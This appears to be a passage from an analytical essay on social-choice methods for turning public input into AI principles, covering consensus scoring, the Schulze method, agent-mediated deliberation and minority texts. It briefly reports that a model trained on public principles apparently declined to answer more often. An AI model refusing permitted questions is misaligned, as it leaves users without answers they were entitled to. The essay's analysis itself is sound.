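The consensus score multiplies the groups' average support together and is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose there are two groups, and one contains 80% of the participants. If 99% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 91% support overall but a consensus score of only 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group supports has less support overall but a higher consensus score, 0.74.

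Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing list of principles. This put the cut-off at 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70, so the second statement would have made the list and the first wouldn't. They chose this cut-off to keep the two lists comparable for training, and they say there was no true reference point for it.

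If the groups stay the same, the measure has some of the properties of score voting. Changing a vote to "agree" can only help a statement. A new participant who agrees with A and disagrees with B can't put B ahead of A, because A's share of agreement can't fall and B's can't rise. But a new participant who passes on A and disagrees with B can put B ahead, since neither vote counts as agreement. For example, if the other group supports the two statements equally, and in the participant's own group 9 of 10 voters agree with A and 89 of 100 agree with B, the new votes lower A's share from 90% to 82% and B's from 89% to 88%, which moves B ahead.

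The groups don't have to stay the same, however, because they depend on the votes on all the statements. Suppose 16 out of 20 people agree with a statement. Its consensus could be any of these:

| Groups | Where the four dissenters are | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Ten and ten | Two in each group | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Ten and ten | All in one group | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 |
| Sixteen and four | All in the small group | 1 × 0 = 0 |

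Adding statements could move people between groups and so change another statement's score, even if nobody changes a vote on it, which violates independence. Changing a vote could also change the groups, so monotonicity isn't guaranteed either.

The choice of rule probably mattered less than these examples suggest, because participants mostly agreed with each other. The researchers' decisions before and after the vote may have mattered as much. They left out statements they thought training couldn't implement, such as one asking the AI to report illegal activity. They also merged similar statements by hand and reworded each principle as an instruction to choose one response over another.

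They then trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and the public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes these results as a sign that more democratic alignment is possible. They show that public input needn't make a model worse, but not that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model follows its principles. On a test of how closely a model's answers match US political opinion, the public's model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group, probably because it declined to answer more often.

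Anthropic has since changed the kind of document it uses. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the company's January 2026 constitution as about eighty pages long and based more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. It would be hard to assemble such a text by voting on one-sentence principles, because an argument that runs over several pages can stop making sense if the vote removes one of its steps.

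### A survey that checked a finished charter

The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, drafted a charter of 11 articles and then asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each one, on a five-step scale from "always" to "always not" (*Apertus*, 2025). They left out neutral answers and calculated the share of the remaining answers that were positive. This share averaged 97.3% across the articles and was lowest, at 92.6%, for an article on giving information in fields such as law and medicine without giving licensed advice.

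These were graded answers, but the developers pooled them almost as if they were yes-or-no votes, which affects the order of the articles. The article on response quality had 99.4% agreement, slightly more than the 98.9% for the article on preventing harm. Averaging the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 instead puts preventing harm ahead, 4.88 to 4.67, because 91% of answers said chatbots should always follow that article, compared with 75% for response quality.

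The difference had no practical effect, because every article stayed in the charter. When the developers trained the model on controversial topics, they gave the whole charter to another language model, which scored responses by how well they followed it. The survey didn't give any article more weight than another. The survey could have revealed an unpopular article, but the developers had chosen what to ask about. They plan to open the charter to wider participation later.

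### Choosing statements by the Schulze method

Other systems are designed to produce one statement that a group can accept. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, which drafts such statements from participants' written opinions. It predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, combines the predicted rankings by the *Schulze method*, and revises the winner after participants criticise it.

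The Schulze method always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. To resolve cycles, it compares chains of majority victories, where each chain is as strong as its weakest victory. Suppose four people rank A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and three rank C over A over B. Then A beats B by 7 to 2, B beats C by 6 to 3, and C beats A by 5 to 4. C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5. But A has a chain to C through B, with victories of strength 7 and 6, so the chain has a strength of 6 and A wins.

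The method is monotonic. Ties aside, adding near-copies of a statement can't make that statement win or lose, which is useful when a language model writes the candidates. Like every Condorcet rule, the method fails participation and consistency, and it ignores how strongly people feel.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, apply the Schulze method on a public website where AI agents take part for their users. An agent interviews its user, joins discussions, writes candidate statements and ranks those of others. New statements can arrive at any time, and the Schulze method needs complete rankings, so the website places each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it can make a statement win before any of the other agents has evaluated it:

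| | Existing ranking | With N in second place |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | A, B, C | A, N, B, C |
| Second agent | B, C, A | B, N, C, A |
| Third agent | C, A, B | C, N, A, B |

N now beats A, B and C by two to one each, so it is the Condorcet winner. The agent that wrote N would also rank it, presumably near the top, which strengthens the result. N is nobody's first choice, and the three agents may dislike it once they read it, but they may not look again soon. Low and colleagues found only one ranking per agent in each discussion, which suggests revisions were rare.

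They also compared ten ways of producing a statement, using agents' opinions from ten discussions and two language models as judges. One way applied a Bradley-Terry count to the same rankings as the Schulze method. On complete rankings, this count gives the same order as Borda. The judges rated the Schulze winners slightly more representative of the agents' views and slightly less specific. The instructions for writing the statements made a bigger difference, at least to their specificity. But the judges are a weak basis for finer comparisons. When one language model wrote a statement with instructions to be specific, one judge preferred it to the baseline in 26% of decisive comparisons and the other in 87%.

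A larger concern is that the rankings may not represent the users. Agents' opinions were more alike when the agents acted on their own than after they had interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through the website's own agents ever revised one. The Schulze method's properties apply to the rankings that agents submit, so they protect users only if the agents rank statements as the users would. The winning statements don't bind any developer or government.

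### Influence without a formula

Some developers are testing processes with no voting rule. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, had AI agents discuss how to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Another AI, the Policy Writer, redrafted the budget after each round of discussion, and its last draft was the result.

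In about 6,000 discussions with simulated people, an agent had more influence if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Its influence also depended on the language model behind it. Averaging everyone's preferred budget would avoid all of these effects, because an average weights every participant equally.

An average would reward exaggeration, however, as it does with grades. In the discussions, agents that stated their preferred budget in numbers gained influence, but less if they exaggerated. The Policy Writer may have discounted extreme demands, which an average can't do.

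Anthis and colleagues then ran an experiment with 746 people, each alongside simulated participants. People preferred having an agent speak for them over giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone, but most liked speaking for themselves best. They rated the agents' discussions as fair, although the simulations suggest that people's influence would depend on how they instruct their agents.

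A developer can also record the positions that lose. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for AI models that serve a whole country. When informed people still disagree about a question of values, and the disagreement follows social groups, the document would contain a main text and one or more minority texts with equal standing. On the polygyny prompt, for example, a minority text could preserve the request for Islamic context, which CoVal-core drops. Later reviews could make a minority text the main one, and a group whose view was always in the minority could cite the record.

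Someone must still decide which disagreements qualify. Beltoft and colleagues give that power to a deliberative committee, and insist that any design should specify whether public input binds the people in charge or only informs them. In their simulations, the document remained stable even if half of the contributing citizens acted in bad faith, but only assuming that three quarters of the committee acted in good faith.
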